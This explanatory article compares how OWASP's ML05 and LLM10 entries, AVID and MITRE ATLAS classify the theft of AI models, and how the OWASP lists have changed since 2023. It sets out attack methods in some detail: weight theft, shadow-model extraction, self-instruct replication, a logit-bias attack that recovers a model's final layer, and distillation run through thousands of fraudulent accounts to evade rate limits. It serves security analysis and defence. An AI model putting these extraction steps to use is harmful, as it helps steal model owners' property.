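# How OWASP, AVID and MITRE ATLAS classify the theft of AI models

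## What model theft is and which catalogues list it

Model theft means obtaining an AI model, or a working copy of one, without the owner's permission. The term covers technically very different acts. An intruder might download model files from a company's server, or a paying customer might collect enough answers from a chatbot to train an imitation of it. Training a large model can cost millions of dollars, according to OWASP's *AI Security Overview*, so a copy is valuable to a competitor. A copy is also useful to an attacker, who can search it at leisure for weaknesses that the original shares.

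Model theft has had at least one code in four public catalogues of security threats to AI. Two of them, the Machine Learning Security Top 10 and the Top 10 for LLM Applications, come from OWASP (the Open Worldwide Application Security Project), a largely volunteer community that publishes free guidance on software security. An LLM is a large language model, the kind behind chatbots. The other two are the taxonomy of AVID (the AI Vulnerability Database) and ATLAS, from the American research non-profit MITRE.

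### Models, weights and queries

A trained model consists of an architecture, which specifies a calculation, and a very large set of numbers used in that calculation, called parameters or weights. During training, software runs examples through the model, measures how far each output is from the desired one, and adjusts the numbers slightly. These numbers hold what the model has learned, and OWASP's *Runtime conventional security threats* describes them as "the regularities extracted during the training process".

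After training, a model's weights are stored in files that a person can copy like any others. OWASP's *Development-time threats* lists what else a model often needs, including configuration files, the code that runs it, and the tokenizer, which splits text into the units the model works on. A thief with the weights, these other pieces and suitable hardware can run the model.

Most users never handle the model's files and instead use the model through an API (application programming interface). Their program sends an input over the network, and the provider runs the model on its own machines and returns an output. This is typically the only way to access the largest closed models. Other developers publish their models' weights for anyone to download, and OWASP omits the threat of theft for these models because the weights are already public.

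### Three places where theft can happen

The OWASP AI Exchange has the clearest overview of the ways to steal a model. The security specialist Rob van der Veer founded it in 2022, and it covers AI threats and the controls against them in more than 300 pages. It is separate from the two OWASP top tens and does not rank threats. Its editors sort threats by attack surface, the place where the attacker gets in, so they list model theft three times. In an earlier version, OWASP called these "three very different attacks, with similar impacts" and explained that it kept them separate because each attack surface needs different controls.

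Thieves can steal a model from the development environment, where engineers build and store it before release. OWASP's *Development-time threats* lists insider access, compromised repositories and weak storage controls as the ways they get in, and it counts the supply chain as part of the environment. Some forms of training expose the model in more places. In federated learning, many devices each train a local copy and send it to a central server, so a thief can target the copies in transit as well as the one on the server.

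Weights can also be stolen from the live system. A provider has to keep them on the machines that answer customers, and an intruder who breaks in may find them in storage, in memory, in executable files or on their way between machines. Weight theft means taking the stored model files from either environment, whether through a break-in, an insider leak or a supplier failure.

The remaining route needs no break-in, because the attacker uses the model as any customer would. In the method that OWASP's *Input threats* describes, the attacker sends the model many varied inputs, records the outputs, and trains a new model on the pairs so that it responds as the original does. This is the usual form of model extraction, which means copying a model's behaviour, or recovering part of its internals, by sending it queries and using the answers. OWASP's *LLM10* calls a substitute trained this way a shadow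 model, and ATLAS calls it a "proxy model". Its owner can use it as a product or to practise attacks on the original.

The Exchange's heading for the query route, "model exfiltration", can mislead, because in ordinary security usage exfiltration means carrying data out of a network, which is closer to weight theft. OWASP's alternative names for the query route are model stealing, model extraction, model distillation and model theft by use. OWASP has also dropped the word "theft" from all three of its headings. In a 2025 snapshot of the Exchange, the titles of the development and query entries still included "model theft", and the entry for the live system was called "direct runtime model theft". The current titles are "direct development-time model leak", "direct runtime model leak" and "model exfiltration".

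Weight theft can yield an exact copy of the model, which the thief can run without the owner's rate limits, access checks or monitoring. The thief can use this copy to extract training data or to try malicious prompts until one works. Model extraction yields a copy that approximates the original's behaviour. OWASP considers such a copy useful mainly for evasion attacks, in which a crafted input leads a model to a wrong decision, and says that other input attacks need a much more detailed copy than extraction can typically provide.

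An approximate copy of a model can still do a lot of damage. The earlier Exchange text describes attackers who develop an evasion attack on a substitute, whose internals they can see, and then try it on the original, whose internals they cannot. OWASP judges that attacks prepared even on simple substitutes "tend to transfer very well". The current text adds, based on a claim Anthropic made in February 2026, that a competitor's copy may lack the original's protections against harmful output.

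Two kinds of attack fit this division badly. OWASP puts side-channel attacks under the live-system route. In these, the attacker infers secrets from indirect signals such as response times, power draw or electromagnetic emissions, and may get only the model's structure or a few parameter values instead of the exact weights. OWASP also includes in the query route attackers who collect input-output pairs by harvesting logs or intercepting traffic. These attackers may have broken into a server, but the pairs only let them build an approximation of the model.

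### Four catalogues

| Catalogue | Publisher | First release | Current version and status | Unit of classification | Intended user |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Machine Learning Security Top 10 | OWASP | 2023 | 2023 list, still a draft (v0.3) | Ranked risk | Developers, machine learning engineers and operators, application security experts |
| Top 10 for LLM Applications | OWASP GenAI Security Project | 2023 | 2026 edition, published August 2026 | Ranked risk | Developers, architects, security teams and their chiefs |
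| AVID taxonomy | AI Vulnerability Database | Undated | Unnumbered | Effect category | Auditors; developers, through a second view |
| ATLAS | MITRE | June 2021 (earliest listed update) | Continuously updated; 101 techniques in August 2026 | Attacker technique | Security teams and red teams |

The OWASP machine learning list is much less settled than the other OWASP list. OWASP (2023) issued version 0.3 as a draft under frequent modification, and the project page still carries the same notice. Entry names have also changed. ML01:2023 is "Adversarial Attack" in Security Boulevard's *Reviewing the OWASP Machine Learning Top 10 Risks* (2023) but "Input Manipulation Attack" in version 0.3, so it is safest to cite the list's codes with a version number.

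The LLM list has had far more attention. OWASP (2023) released version 0.5 on May 4, 2023, five weeks after announcing the project. The current edition is the third, and OWASP (2026) dates it to August 3, 2026.

OWASP's top-ten list for LLM applications now has no entry named model theft, as the ten categories in SC Media's *OWASP updates top 10 security risks for LLM applications* confirm. This doesn't necessarily mean that anyone judged model theft harmless. The editors of a top-ten list rank only ten risks and leave out the rest, including some that they consider real. OWASP's *AI Security Overview* describes top tens as documents for awareness and calls the LLM list intentionally incomplete.

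AVID mainly maintains a database of evidence about failures in general-purpose AI systems. AVID's *Taxonomy Library* presents the taxonomy as a way to classify these records and score their risk. Auditors use the "effect view", which has three domains (security, ethics and performance), each divided into categories and subcategories. Developers use the "lifecycle view", which has six stages, from business understanding to deployment. Together, the two views place each record by domain, subcategory and stage. AVID likens its taxonomy "in spirit" to ATLAS, but the likeness is loose because an effect category identifies the kind of failure without specifying how anyone caused it.

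ATLAS classifies how attackers carry out their attacks. MITRE modelled it on ATT&CK, its older knowledge base of conventional cyberattacks, and draws the content from observed attacks and from demonstrations by red teams, which attack systems to test them. ATLAS is organised into tactics and techniques. A tactic is an attacker's goal at one stage of an operation, and a technique is a way of reaching it. MITRE's *Updates* (2025) introduced a maturity field that records the level of evidence for each technique. For example, "feasible" means that someone has shown the technique to work in a research or academic setting, so a technique's inclusion in ATLAS does not prove that criminals use it.

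ATLAS is also growing quickly. The September 2025 data had 15 tactics, 66 techniques and 46 sub-techniques. By August 2026, Expel's *What is MITRE ATLAS?* listed 16 tactics, 101 techniques and 77 sub-techniques.

Suppose an intruder steals a password, reaches a model store and downloads the weights. An analyst working with ATLAS would record each of these steps. AVID would hold one record of the failure, tagged with its effect and lifecycle stage. A top-ten list would cover only the general risk that the incident illustrates, not the incident itself. The resulting codes classify different things, so they should not be treated as equivalent.

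Cross-references between the catalogues help less than they seem to, because entries do not always match one to one. OWASP (2026) announced expanded mappings from the LLM list to ATLAS and other frameworks, and the AI Exchange has similar links. One Exchange entry, for example, covers two attacks related to model theft. In model inversion, an attacker reconstructs training data from a model's answers, and in membership inference, the attacker works out whether a given person was in that data. The entry links to two separate entries in the machine learning list, two sub-techniques in ATLAS, and a single entry in the LLM list, sensitive information disclosure, which is much broader than either attack.

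### Where the labels have consequences

Security teams work from these lists. Real Python's *OWASP LLM Top 10* describes the LLM list as a coverage checklist for threat modelling and red teaming, so the label given to a threat determines which controls teams look for. For the development environment, OWASP recommends encryption, staff screening, separate storage areas with restricted access, and computing set-ups that hide the parameters even from the engineers. For the live system, the advice includes access control and a trusted execution environment, which is a protected enclave that isolates the model's computation. The main tools against extraction are rate limits, control over who may query the model, and monitoring for users who seem to be covering the input space methodically.

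Copying a model and extracting it through queries require different defences. Rate limits don't stop a disgruntled engineer from copying the model, and encrypted storage doesn't stop a customer from extracting it with a script. A watermark, a hidden marker that the owner embeds in the model, can be good evidence that somebody took the model itself. OWASP rates it as less effective for proving extraction, because the thief's queries typically don't include the inputs that would reveal it. OWASP also acknowledges that extraction is hard to prevent where a model allows intensive use, since heavy and varied querying may be innocent.

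The label also matters for scope. *Model extraction and theft*, a draft certification page from the security standards body HITRUST, links security requirements to this threat and marks it as applying to predictive and rule-based models, which leaves out generative models. An assessor who followed the page to the letter would not ask a language model's owner to meet any of the linked requirements because of this threat, although language models are as open to theft as any other. The page also lists entries from a framework by the software company Databricks, including "model assets leak" as well as "model theft", so a team that searched the framework only for "model theft" would miss material that the page lists as relevant.

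Labels also affect statistics. OWASP tested its experts' vote against incident data for the first time for the 2026 LLM list. Steve Wilson, the project's co-chair, told ReversingLabs that the team gathered 7,714 incidents from public vulnerability databases and an AI-harm database, and built classifiers, which identified 6,639 with enough detail to sort. The other 1,075, about one in seven, had too little detail to use.

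Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents* reports that practitioners kept prompt injection, the manipulation of a model through crafted input, first in OWASP's top ten, although it would have missed the list on incident counts alone. OWASP's explanation is that teams defend against it heavily, so fewer clear-cut cases reach a public database. This is plausible, and it would apply at least as well to model theft, since owners may never notice an extraction and have little reason to publicize a leak. Any thefts that did reach the databases are even harder to find in the ranking, because none of the ten categories is named after model theft.

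## The two OWASP entries of 2023: ML05 and LLM10

In 2023, OWASP's top ten lists for machine learning and for LLMs each had an entry called Model Theft. The machine learning entry, ML05, covers access to a model's parameters. The LLM entry, LLM10, also covers customers who copy a model by training another one on its answers. OWASP merged LLM10 into a broader category, Unbounded Consumption, in the LLM list's 2025 edition.

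### ML05: access to a model's parameters

In version 0.3 of the machine learning list, OWASP defines model theft as what happens "when an attacker gains access to the model's parameters". This covers access by any route, including a break-in, a stolen laptop or a leaked file. It also covers queries if they reveal the parameters. For example, if a model computes y = ax + b, an attacker can submit x = 0 to get b and x = 1 to get a + b, which reveals both parameters in two queries. Large language models have billions of parameters, and an attacker who trains an imitation on their answers ends up with different ones, so the definition doesn't cover that attack.

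The entry has a single scenario, in which the attacker works for a competitor of the company that built the model. The attacker reverse engineers the model, either by disassembling its binary code or by obtaining its training data and algorithm, and then recreates it for the competitor's use. Disassembly fits the definition if the software contains the parameters, as it does when a model runs on the customer's device. Retraining falls outside the definition, because someone with the data and the algorithm can train a similar model without seeing the original's parameters.

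Neither the definition nor the scenario mentions copying a model through queries. The contributors clearly knew that attackers use APIs, because the same draft describes this in ML03, its entry on model inversion. Rob van der Veer, whose AI Exchange separates theft through queries from the theft of files, is also one of the draft's three lead authors. Some secondary guides still link ML05 to extraction. PointGuard AI's glossary entry *Model Extraction* covers diverse queries and adaptive sampling and then lists ML05:2023 as a resource, although ML05 contains almost no advice about queries.

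OWASP recommends seven controls: encryption, access control, regular backups, obfuscation, watermarking, legal protection, and monitoring of the model's use. The advice on encryption and backups mentions the model's code, its training data and "other sensitive information". None of the seven controls mentions the parameters, although the definition covers only them. Encryption and access control make theft harder, and obfuscation slows the disassembly in the scenario. Watermarks, patents and trade secrets mostly help after a theft, when the owner has to prove it or go to court. Monitoring is the control most likely to catch somebody copying the model with queries.

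Backups don't belong on this list. OWASP recommends them so that the owner can recover the model after a theft, but a thief who copies files leaves the originals in place. Backups can restore files that an attacker has deleted or locked, but they can't undo copying, and each backup is another copy the owner has to protect.

OWASP scores the entry 4 for exploitability, 3 for detectability and 4 for "technical", and labels all three scores "moderate". The meaning of the technical score is unclear. It appears in the impact column, but elsewhere in the draft OWASP labels a technical score of 5 "difficult" and explains it by the skill the attack requires. ML05's 4 could therefore mean either fairly serious damage or a fairly difficult attack. The impact column also lists harm to the confidentiality of the training data and to the developer's reputation, but omits the financial loss described in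 the scenario.

OWASP warns that the chart is "only a sample" based on one scenario and that the actual risk depends on the system. The scores apply to a competitor who reverse engineers a model, not to extraction, so they are a poor basis for ranking model theft against other threats.

OWASP does not appear to have revised the entry since, and the list remains a draft. A Japanese translation, *ML05:2023 モデル盗用 (Model Theft)*, has the same definition, controls and scores as version 0.3. OWASP's overview of its AI projects, in the AI Exchange, describes the LLM list but not the machine learning list.

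### How model theft joined the LLM list

Model theft was a late addition to the LLM list. Version 0.5, a preview from OWASP (2023), had no entry on it, and LLM10 was Insecure Plugins. Its only reference to the risk was a line in the supply chain entry recommending adversarial robustness training "to help detect extraction queries". For version 0.9, the release candidate, OWASP (2023) merged two entries and used the free place for a risk that had "just missed" version 0.5. Comparing the two lists shows that the merged entries concerned plugins and that the added risk was Model Theft.

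The dates of these drafts are unreliable. OWASP dates version 0.5 to May 4, which must be too early, because the draft links to a news article from June 2023. Both drafts give July 1, 2023 as the date of first publication, and the other draft gives it even for the Model Theft entry, which version 0.5 didn't contain. That entry probably appeared in July, since OWASP (2023) published version 1.0, with Model Theft in tenth place, on August 1.

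Version 1.1, which OWASP (2023) published on October 16, has six examples of model theft, down from eight in version 0.9. The editors merged the example of a misconfigured server into the one about break-ins. They dropped the example of an attacker who rents out cheap graphics processors, the chips that run most large models, and copies the models customers load onto them. This is a realistic worry for a company that rents its hardware, but version 1.1 has only a vaguer scenario about a security failure in the supply chain. The editors also added two controls, a model registry and watermarking. Version 1.1 lists the registry among the examples of vulnerability, evidently by mistake.

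### Break-ins, leaks and side channels

In the final text of LLM10, OWASP defines model theft as "unauthorized access and exfiltration", and includes cases where an attacker physically steals a model, copies it, or extracts its weights to create a functional equivalent. This wording fits the theft of files better than copying through queries, because a paying customer has authorised access and receives answers rather than weights. But three of the entry's six examples involve queries, so the examples show its scope better than the definition does.

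Two of the examples concern stored files. In one, an attacker exploits a weakness in a company's infrastructure, such as a misconfigured network, to reach the repository that holds its models. In the other, a disgruntled employee leaks the model or related material. OWASP adds that a public leak helps other attackers mount "gray box" attacks, in which they already know something about how the target works.

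A prominent leak occurred a few months before the entry appeared. In early 2023, Meta offered LLaMA, a family of language models, to researchers who applied for access. Computing's *Meta's large language model LLaMA leaks online* reports that a torrent, a link for downloading files from other users, appeared on the forum 4chan on March 3, a week after Meta began receiving requests. *Runaway LLaMA*, from the education company DeepLearning.AI, reports that the link gave access to the entire package and lists models of 7 billion to 65 billion parameters. Fortune's *Meta's large language model leak awakens debate over open or closed A.I* (2023) quotes Vice, which described the leak as the first time a major technology firm's proprietary AI model had leaked to the public.

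OWASP links to coverage of the leak in the entry's references without assigning it to an example. The insider route is the closest match, but an imperfect one. Fortune notes that Meta had made the model available to approved researchers and government organisations, so the source may well have been an outsider with permission rather than a disgruntled employee. Strong authentication does little to stop someone who is entitled to the files. ML05 fits the leak more easily, since everyone who downloaded the torrent gained access to the parameters.

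The side-channel example is harder to understand. The attacker bypasses the model's input filters, performs a side-channel attack, and sends the weights and architecture details to a machine they control. But an attacker doesn't need to bypass input filters to measure response times or power draw. The example looks more like prompt injection, where the manipulated system sends out data. Version 0.9 had a more recognisable scenario, in which attackers coerce an employee of a hosting platform into carrying out the side-channel attack, but OWASP left it out of version 1.1.

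### Copying through queries

The three remaining examples all involve model extraction. In the shadow-model example, the attacker uses carefully crafted inputs and prompt injection. In topic-focused extraction, the attacker sends many prompts on one subject and uses the answers to fine-tune (further train) another model. In functional replication, the attacker has the target model generate the training data, an approach called self-instruct.

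These examples overlap, because a model copied topic by topic is also a shadow model, so a real case could often fit more than one of them. The references don't help much with the choice. OWASP links to ATLAS only once, for the ML Model Access tactic, although ATLAS has separate techniques for several of these routes.

OWASP lists three limits on topic-focused extraction. First, the attacker needs many targeted prompts, because unspecific ones produce useless answers. Second, the model will hallucinate, or make up, some answers, so the attacker may not be able to extract the entire model. Third, the copy can only be partial.

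The protection these limits give an owner depends on what the attacker wants. Hallucinated answers are a defect for a competitor building a product, but they accurately show how the target behaves, which helps an attacker who wants a copy to practise attacks on. A partial copy can also be enough, since a company that wants a chatbot for tax questions doesn't need it to write poetry.

Alpaca, a model from Stanford University, is the best-known case of self-instruct among the entry's references. The university's Center for Research on Foundation Models (CRFM) described the method in *Alpaca* (2023). The researchers gave text-davinci-003, an OpenAI model that customers could query through a paid API, 175 human-written pairs of instructions and answers as examples and prompted it to generate more. This produced 52,000 instructions with answers for less than $500. The researchers then fine-tuned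 LLaMA on them.

The Decoder's *Stanford's Alpaca shows that OpenAI may have a problem* puts the cost of making Alpaca at less than $600. It reports that Alpaca, built on the 7-billion-parameter version of LLaMA, performed comparably to OpenAI's model in tests but hallucinated more. The cost was low partly because Meta had already paid for the much more expensive training that gave LLaMA its general command of language.

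According to Stanford's project notes, the team also saved money by having the model generate 20 instructions at once and by taking one example of each instead of the original method's two or three. At 20 per request, 52,000 instructions would take 2,600 requests if the team discarded none. An ordinary business customer might send that many, so a provider who only counted requests would have had little reason to notice.

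Functional replication avoids only some of the limitations of ordinary extraction, although OWASP claims that it "bypasses the limitations". The attacker doesn't have to write thousands of targeted prompts, because the target model writes them. But the method doesn't filter out hallucinated answers, which go into the training data with the rest. A replica with test results comparable to the target's is also still far from a complete copy.

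The entry includes a caveat that replication was not an attack in this research, although an attacker could use the same approach on a proprietary model with a public API. Whether replication counts as an attack therefore depends on who does it and why, which a provider can't reliably tell from the queries. ML05 would exclude Alpaca for a different reason, since nobody at Stanford gained access to the parameters of OpenAI's model.

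### What the nine controls can reach

OWASP lists nine controls for LLM10 but only occasionally says which examples they address. The table matches each control to the routes it could plausibly affect.

| Control | Routes it can affect | Main gap |
|---|---|---|
| Access controls and strong authentication for repositories, with checks on suppliers | Break-in, insider leak, supplier failure | People who need access for their work |
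| Central registry of models | Break-in, insider leak | Copies kept outside the registry |
| Limits on the model's access to networks, internal services and APIs | Side-channel example | Answers that customers receive in the normal way |
| Monitoring of repository access logs | Break-in, insider leak | Queries, which never touch the repository |
| Automated deployment with tracking and approvals | Break-in, insider leak | Queries to a properly deployed model |
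| Defences against prompt injection | Side-channel example, some shadow models | Ordinary prompts |
| Rate limits, filters and detection of extraction | Shadow model, topic-focused extraction, functional replication | Slow querying, or querying from many accounts |
| Adversarial robustness training and physical security | Theft of hardware; the query routes, doubtfully | Extraction with ordinary questions |
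| Watermarking | None directly; helps to prove a theft | Weaker evidence after extraction |

Half of the examples involve queries, but only the control that combines rate limits, filters and detection directly targets them. The advice on adversarial robustness training comes from the supply chain entry in version 0.5, where it was also doubtful. Such training teaches a model to cope with deliberately misleading inputs, but extraction queries can be normal questions, which a model that resists manipulation will still answer.

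Some of OWASP's guidance matches defenses to the wrong attacks. It describes access controls as particularly relevant to "the first three common examples", a phrase left over from version 0.9, where these were a break-in, an insider leak and a misconfigured server. The third example is now the shadow model, which an attacker can build without access to the model repository. OWASP also recommends restricting the model's network access for all the examples. That could stop a manipulated model from sending data to an outside server, but not an employee from copying the model to a memory stick or a customer from saving its answers.

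Other organisations' guidance treats the two entries as if they covered the same threat. In a table of security controls for model weights, the American research organisation RAND lists both LLM10 and ML05 (which it calls "Model Stealing Attack") among the threats that encrypting the weights and restricting access would mitigate. This is reasonable for ML05. For LLM10, it holds for the break-in, the insider leak and perhaps the side-channel example. Encrypting the weights would not have hindered Alpaca, because OpenAI's own system ran the model and returned the answers.

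### Routes covered by each entry

In the table below, "definition only" means that the wording of the definition covers a route that OWASP gives no example or scenario for.

| Route | ML05:2023 | LLM10:2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Break-in to a model repository | Definition only | Yes, as an example and a scenario |
| Insider leak | Definition only; awkward if the insider already had access | Yes, as an example and a scenario |
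| Supplier failure | Definition only | Yes, as a scenario |
| Physical theft | Definition only | Named in the definition, without an example |
| Disassembly of the model's software | Yes, in the scenario | Not named |
| Retraining from stolen data and algorithm | In the scenario, but outside the definition | Not named |
| Side-channel attack | Only if it reveals parameters | Yes, as an example and a scenario |
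| Shadow model built from queries | No | Yes, as an example and a scenario |
| Topic-focused extraction | No | Yes, as an example with three stated limits |
| Functional replication by self-instruct | No | Yes, as an example, but not when done as research |

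## What changed when OWASP moved model theft into Unbounded Consumption

In the 2025 edition of the LLM list, OWASP retired the Model Theft entry and gave its number, LLM10, to a new category. *LLM10:2025 Unbounded Consumption* covers applications that let users run "excessive and uncontrolled inferences". Inference is the computation a model performs to answer a query. *OWASP Top 10 LLM And GenAI Security Risks And Preventions*, a guide from the security company SecureLayer7, lists Model Theft and Model Denial of Service among the older entries that OWASP merged into other categories.

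OWASP reasons that attackers with different aims exploit the same weakness, which is that the operator answers more queries than it should. Someone who wants to take a service down floods it with queries or sends a few very demanding ones. Much the same methods can run up the operator's bill, because many companies pay a cloud provider for each use of a model. OWASP calls this "denial of wallet". A competitor who wants a copy of the model also sends many queries, but saves the answers as training data.

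### What OWASP kept and what it dropped

Four of the seven examples in the 2025 entry concern overload and cost. The other three concern theft through queries or side channels, and all three have counterparts in the 2023 entry. The 2025 entry omits the earlier examples of theft from storage.

| Item in the 2023 entry | LLM10:2025 |
|---|---|
| Break-in to a model repository | No example or scenario; access controls for repositories remain |
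| Insider leak | No example or scenario; a remark on insider risk and a link about the LLaMA leak remain |
| Supplier failure | No scenario, and no advice on checking suppliers |
| Shadow model | Kept, as "Model Extraction via API" |
| Topic-focused extraction | No separate example; its three stated limits are gone |
| Functional replication | Kept, as an example and a scenario; the caveat about research is gone |
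| Side-channel attack | Kept, as an example and a scenario |
| Monitoring of repository access logs | Replaced by monitoring of resource use |
| Physical security | Not named |

Some of what remains from the model theft entry doesn't fit the name Unbounded Consumption. OWASP still recommends strict access controls for model repositories and training environments, a central inventory of models, and approvals for deployment, none of which limits queries. The entry's reference to the LLaMA leak is also odd, because the leak didn't involve queries.

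The more important change is in monitoring. In 2023, OWASP told owners to watch the access logs of their repositories, where an unusual download might show up. In 2025, it told them to look for unusual patterns of resource consumption. An engineer who copies the weights to a personal drive runs no inference, so this monitoring would miss the theft.

OWASP also made the query attacks sound easier than before, by leaving out the limits it had stated in 2023.

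Weight theft doesn't clearly fit either of the two closest entries in the 2025 list, Supply Chain and Sensitive Information Disclosure. OWASP summarises Supply Chain as vulnerabilities that affect the integrity of training data, models and deployment. Theft breaches a model's confidentiality but not its integrity, so a leak by a supplier would fit the entry in how it happened but not in the harm it caused. The summary of Sensitive Information Disclosure starts with personal and financial details. An analyst could argue that weights are sensitive information too, but this would stretch a category about what an application reveals to cover a stolen file.

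### How logprobs can reveal a model's final layer

The 2025 entry has one new control aimed specifically at extraction, which is to limit the exposure of logits and logprobs. A logit is the raw score a model gives to a possible next token. A logprob is the logarithm of the token's probability, which the model computes from the logits. The entry's references include *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model*, in which Carlini, Paleka and colleagues (2024) used this information to recover parameters from OpenAI's commercial models.

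In its last step, a language model multiplies a list of *h* numbers, called the hidden state, by a matrix **W**. The result is a list of *l* logits, one for each token in the vocabulary. The hidden state is much shorter than the list of logits. In the LLaMA models, for example, *h* was between 4,096 and 8,192, while *l* was 32,000.

An attacker can use this difference in length to find *h*. For example, a toy model with *h* = 2 and a vocabulary of five tokens produces five logits for every prompt, but computes all five from two numbers. Once the attacker has two independent sets of logits, every further set is a weighted sum of those two, which reveals that *h* is 2.

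For a real model, the attacker sends more than *h* random prompts and collects the logits in a large table. The attacker then finds *h* by using singular value decomposition to count the independent directions in the table. The same calculation yields **W** · **G**, the final layer multiplied by an unknown *h* × *h* matrix. The attacker can't work out **G** from the outputs, because models with different **W** can produce identical outputs.

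The APIs didn't return full sets of logits, so Carlini and colleagues had to reconstruct them. OpenAI's API gave logprobs for the five likeliest tokens and accepted a "logit bias", a number that the customer could add to the score of chosen tokens. A large bias *B* lifts four chosen tokens into the top five, next to the token that was already the likeliest, *R*. For each chosen token *i*, the attacker then computes:

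logit(*i*) − logit(*R*) = logprob(*i*) − logprob(*R*) − *B*

Repeating this with four new tokens at a time covers the whole vocabulary. The attacker needs only the differences between logits, because adding the same amount to every logit leaves the probabilities unchanged.

| OpenAI model | Hidden size | Cost of finding the size | Cost of the final layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| ada | 1,024 | $1 | $4 |
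| babbage | 2,048 | $2 | $12 |
| babbage-002 | 1,536 | $2 | $12 (estimate) |
| gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct | Withheld | $200 | $2,000 (estimate) |
| gpt-3.5-turbo-1106 | Withheld | $800 | $8,000 (estimate) |

OpenAI had approved the experiment and confirmed that all five sizes were correct. The researchers extracted the full layer only from ada and babbage. Once they had corrected for **G**, the results were nearly identical to the real weights. They deleted the data afterwards.

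A final layer is far from a working copy of a model, and Carlini and colleagues saw no obvious way to extend their attack to the other layers. *Model Stealing for Any Low-Rank Language Model* (2024) lists the final layer among the "isolated components" that attacks have stolen, along with prompts and the decoding algorithm (the procedure for choosing each token). The attack is still one of the few query attacks that ML05's definition covers, because the attacker obtains parameters.

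OpenAI and Google changed their APIs after Carlini and colleagues warned them, to block the attack or make it more expensive. The researchers had suggested several defences, including removing the logit bias, adding noise to the logits, and refusing queries that combine a logit bias with logprobs, a combination that makes the attack ten times cheaper.

Hiding logprobs is therefore only a partial fix. With the logit bias alone, an attacker can raise a token's score until it becomes the model's top choice, and the bias needed reveals the logit. The best version of this method took 3.7 queries per logit, compared with a quarter of a query for the main attack. OWASP confusingly tells providers to restrict `logit_bias` "in API responses", although customers send this setting in their requests.

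The control also does nothing against functional replication, which needs only the text of the model's answers. Carlini and colleagues left open whether their attack threatens developers more than distillation does.

### The distillation campaigns that Anthropic disclosed

On February 23, 2026, Anthropic accused three Chinese AI companies of large-scale distillation of its Claude models. According to its *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), the companies generated over 16 million exchanges with Claude through approximately 24,000 fraudulent accounts. MiniMax accounted for over 13 million, Moonshot AI for over 3.4 million and DeepSeek for over 150,000.

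Anthropic says it identified the companies with high confidence from IP addresses, request metadata and signs of shared infrastructure, and that other firms corroborated some of the findings. It also has a stake, since it competes with these companies and uses the same statement to argue for chip export controls. Fortune (2026) reported the charge as an allegation and raised the question of where standard industry practice begins. Anthropic itself calls distillation a legitimate and widely used method, which AI companies routinely apply to their own models.

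If Anthropic's account is right, most of this activity fits OWASP's example of functional replication, because the companies trained their own models on Claude's answers. DeepSeek's campaign is a less clear match because, in some prompts, DeepSeek had Claude grade answers against a rubric so that the grades could serve as rewards in training. This transfers Claude's judgement to another model without copying the answers Claude would have written.

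The accounts were a bigger problem for OWASP's recommended controls. The 16 million exchanges averaged about 667 for each of the 24,000 accounts. Anthropic doesn't say how long the campaigns lasted, but over a month this would be about 22 exchanges a day, which an ordinary programmer could easily exceed. OWASP recommends limiting the requests that "a single source entity" can make in a given period. A provider that treats each account as a separate entity could miss the copying even if it enforced the limit on every account.

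Usage varied a lot around that average. Moonshot used "hundreds" of accounts, so even if it had 999, each would have averaged about 3,400 exchanges. Per-account limits would have been more likely to work against Moonshot, although Anthropic says the mix of account types made the campaign harder to recognise as coordinated.

Anthropic says commercial proxy services, which resell access to Claude, made this possible. One network ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at the same time and mixed the distillation traffic with requests from unrelated customers. When Anthropic banned an account, a new one replaced it.

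Coordination between accounts exposed the campaigns. DeepSeek's accounts shared payment methods and sent synchronised traffic. Anthropic also gives the example of a prompt that asks Claude to act as an expert data analyst, which looks harmless until tens of thousands of variations arrive from hundreds of accounts. OWASP's advice on anomaly detection concerns unusual resource consumption. A team that reads it broadly could apply it here, but the signs that revealed these campaigns were the content of the prompts and the links between accounts.

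### Arguments for and against the merger

The best argument for the merger is that the same controls work against overload and much extraction. Quotas, throttling and usage monitoring restrict a customer who sends too many queries, whatever their motive. Extracting ada's final layer took up to 20 million queries, which is more than enough for a usage monitor to detect. Combining the entries also frees a place in a list of only ten.

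The harms are very different, though. A service can recover once a flood of queries stops, but an owner can't recall a copied model. 0DIN, a bug-bounty programme for AI systems, treats the two separately in its rules. It rates unbounded consumption "Medium" in *Unbounded Consumption* and the exposure of a model's internals "Severe" in *Weights and Layers Disclosure*.

The victims can differ as well. If a company builds a chatbot on a model it rents, a denial-of-wallet attack raises the company's bill, while cloning the model through the same chatbot mainly harms the model's owner. The company may have little reason to look for cloning as long as the attacker's usage stays affordable.

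Some of the shared entry's controls also help model thieves. OWASP recommends dynamic scaling and load balancing to keep a service running under heavy demand, but these also let an attacker collect the model's answers as training data without delay.

Theft also doesn't require excessive use. Stanford's team could have generated the Alpaca data in about 2,600 requests, and DeepSeek's alleged campaign made up only about 1 percent of the exchanges that Anthropic reported. Downloading a model's weights takes no queries. *Understanding and Protecting Against LLM10*, a guide from the security vendor StackHawk, describes the theft in this category as typically high-volume harvesting of answers and "not direct weight download from a hosted API".

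The category's name also draws attention to computing costs. *Resource Consumption Threats in Large Language Models* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) introduces its subject as a matter of efficiency, because infrastructure is limited and costly. Going by the name, a team could reasonably assign LLM10:2025 to whoever manages the cloud budget, which might leave nobody in charge of theft.

The merger is reasonable for extraction that relies on many queries. It works poorly for small-scale or distributed copying, and it leaves weight theft without a clear place in the list.

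### The 2026 edition

The 2026 edition moved Unbounded Consumption from tenth place to sixth, so its code is now LLM06:2026. According to Invicti's *OWASP LLM Top 10 2026* (2026), the community vote counted for three quarters of the ranking and the incident data for one quarter.

Infosecurity Magazine reports that OWASP attributed Unbounded Consumption's rise to the resources and costs involved. Mend.io's *OWASP LLM Top 10 2026* adds that practitioners' votes pushed the category up as they began to see the costs on invoices. The rise therefore doesn't show that OWASP has become more worried about model theft.

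Theft remains part of the category. The definition in Infosecurity Magazine still includes attackers who "steal intellectual property through model cloning". OWASP also still recommends quotas for each source, and sandboxing to stop a model from sending data to outside destinations.

The emphasis has shifted further towards cost, however. Invicti describes the new entry as built around cost asymmetry: an attacker can trigger very expensive computation for almost nothing. Reasoning models, which produce long intermediate steps before they answer, make this worse, and so do agents that turn one request into many. OWASP therefore no longer considers counting requests enough, and calls for spending caps, token-based cost controls, and circuit breakers that stop runaway agents. Citadelo's *OWASP LLM Top 10 2026* (2026) explains that the circuit breakers limit loops and recursion depth.

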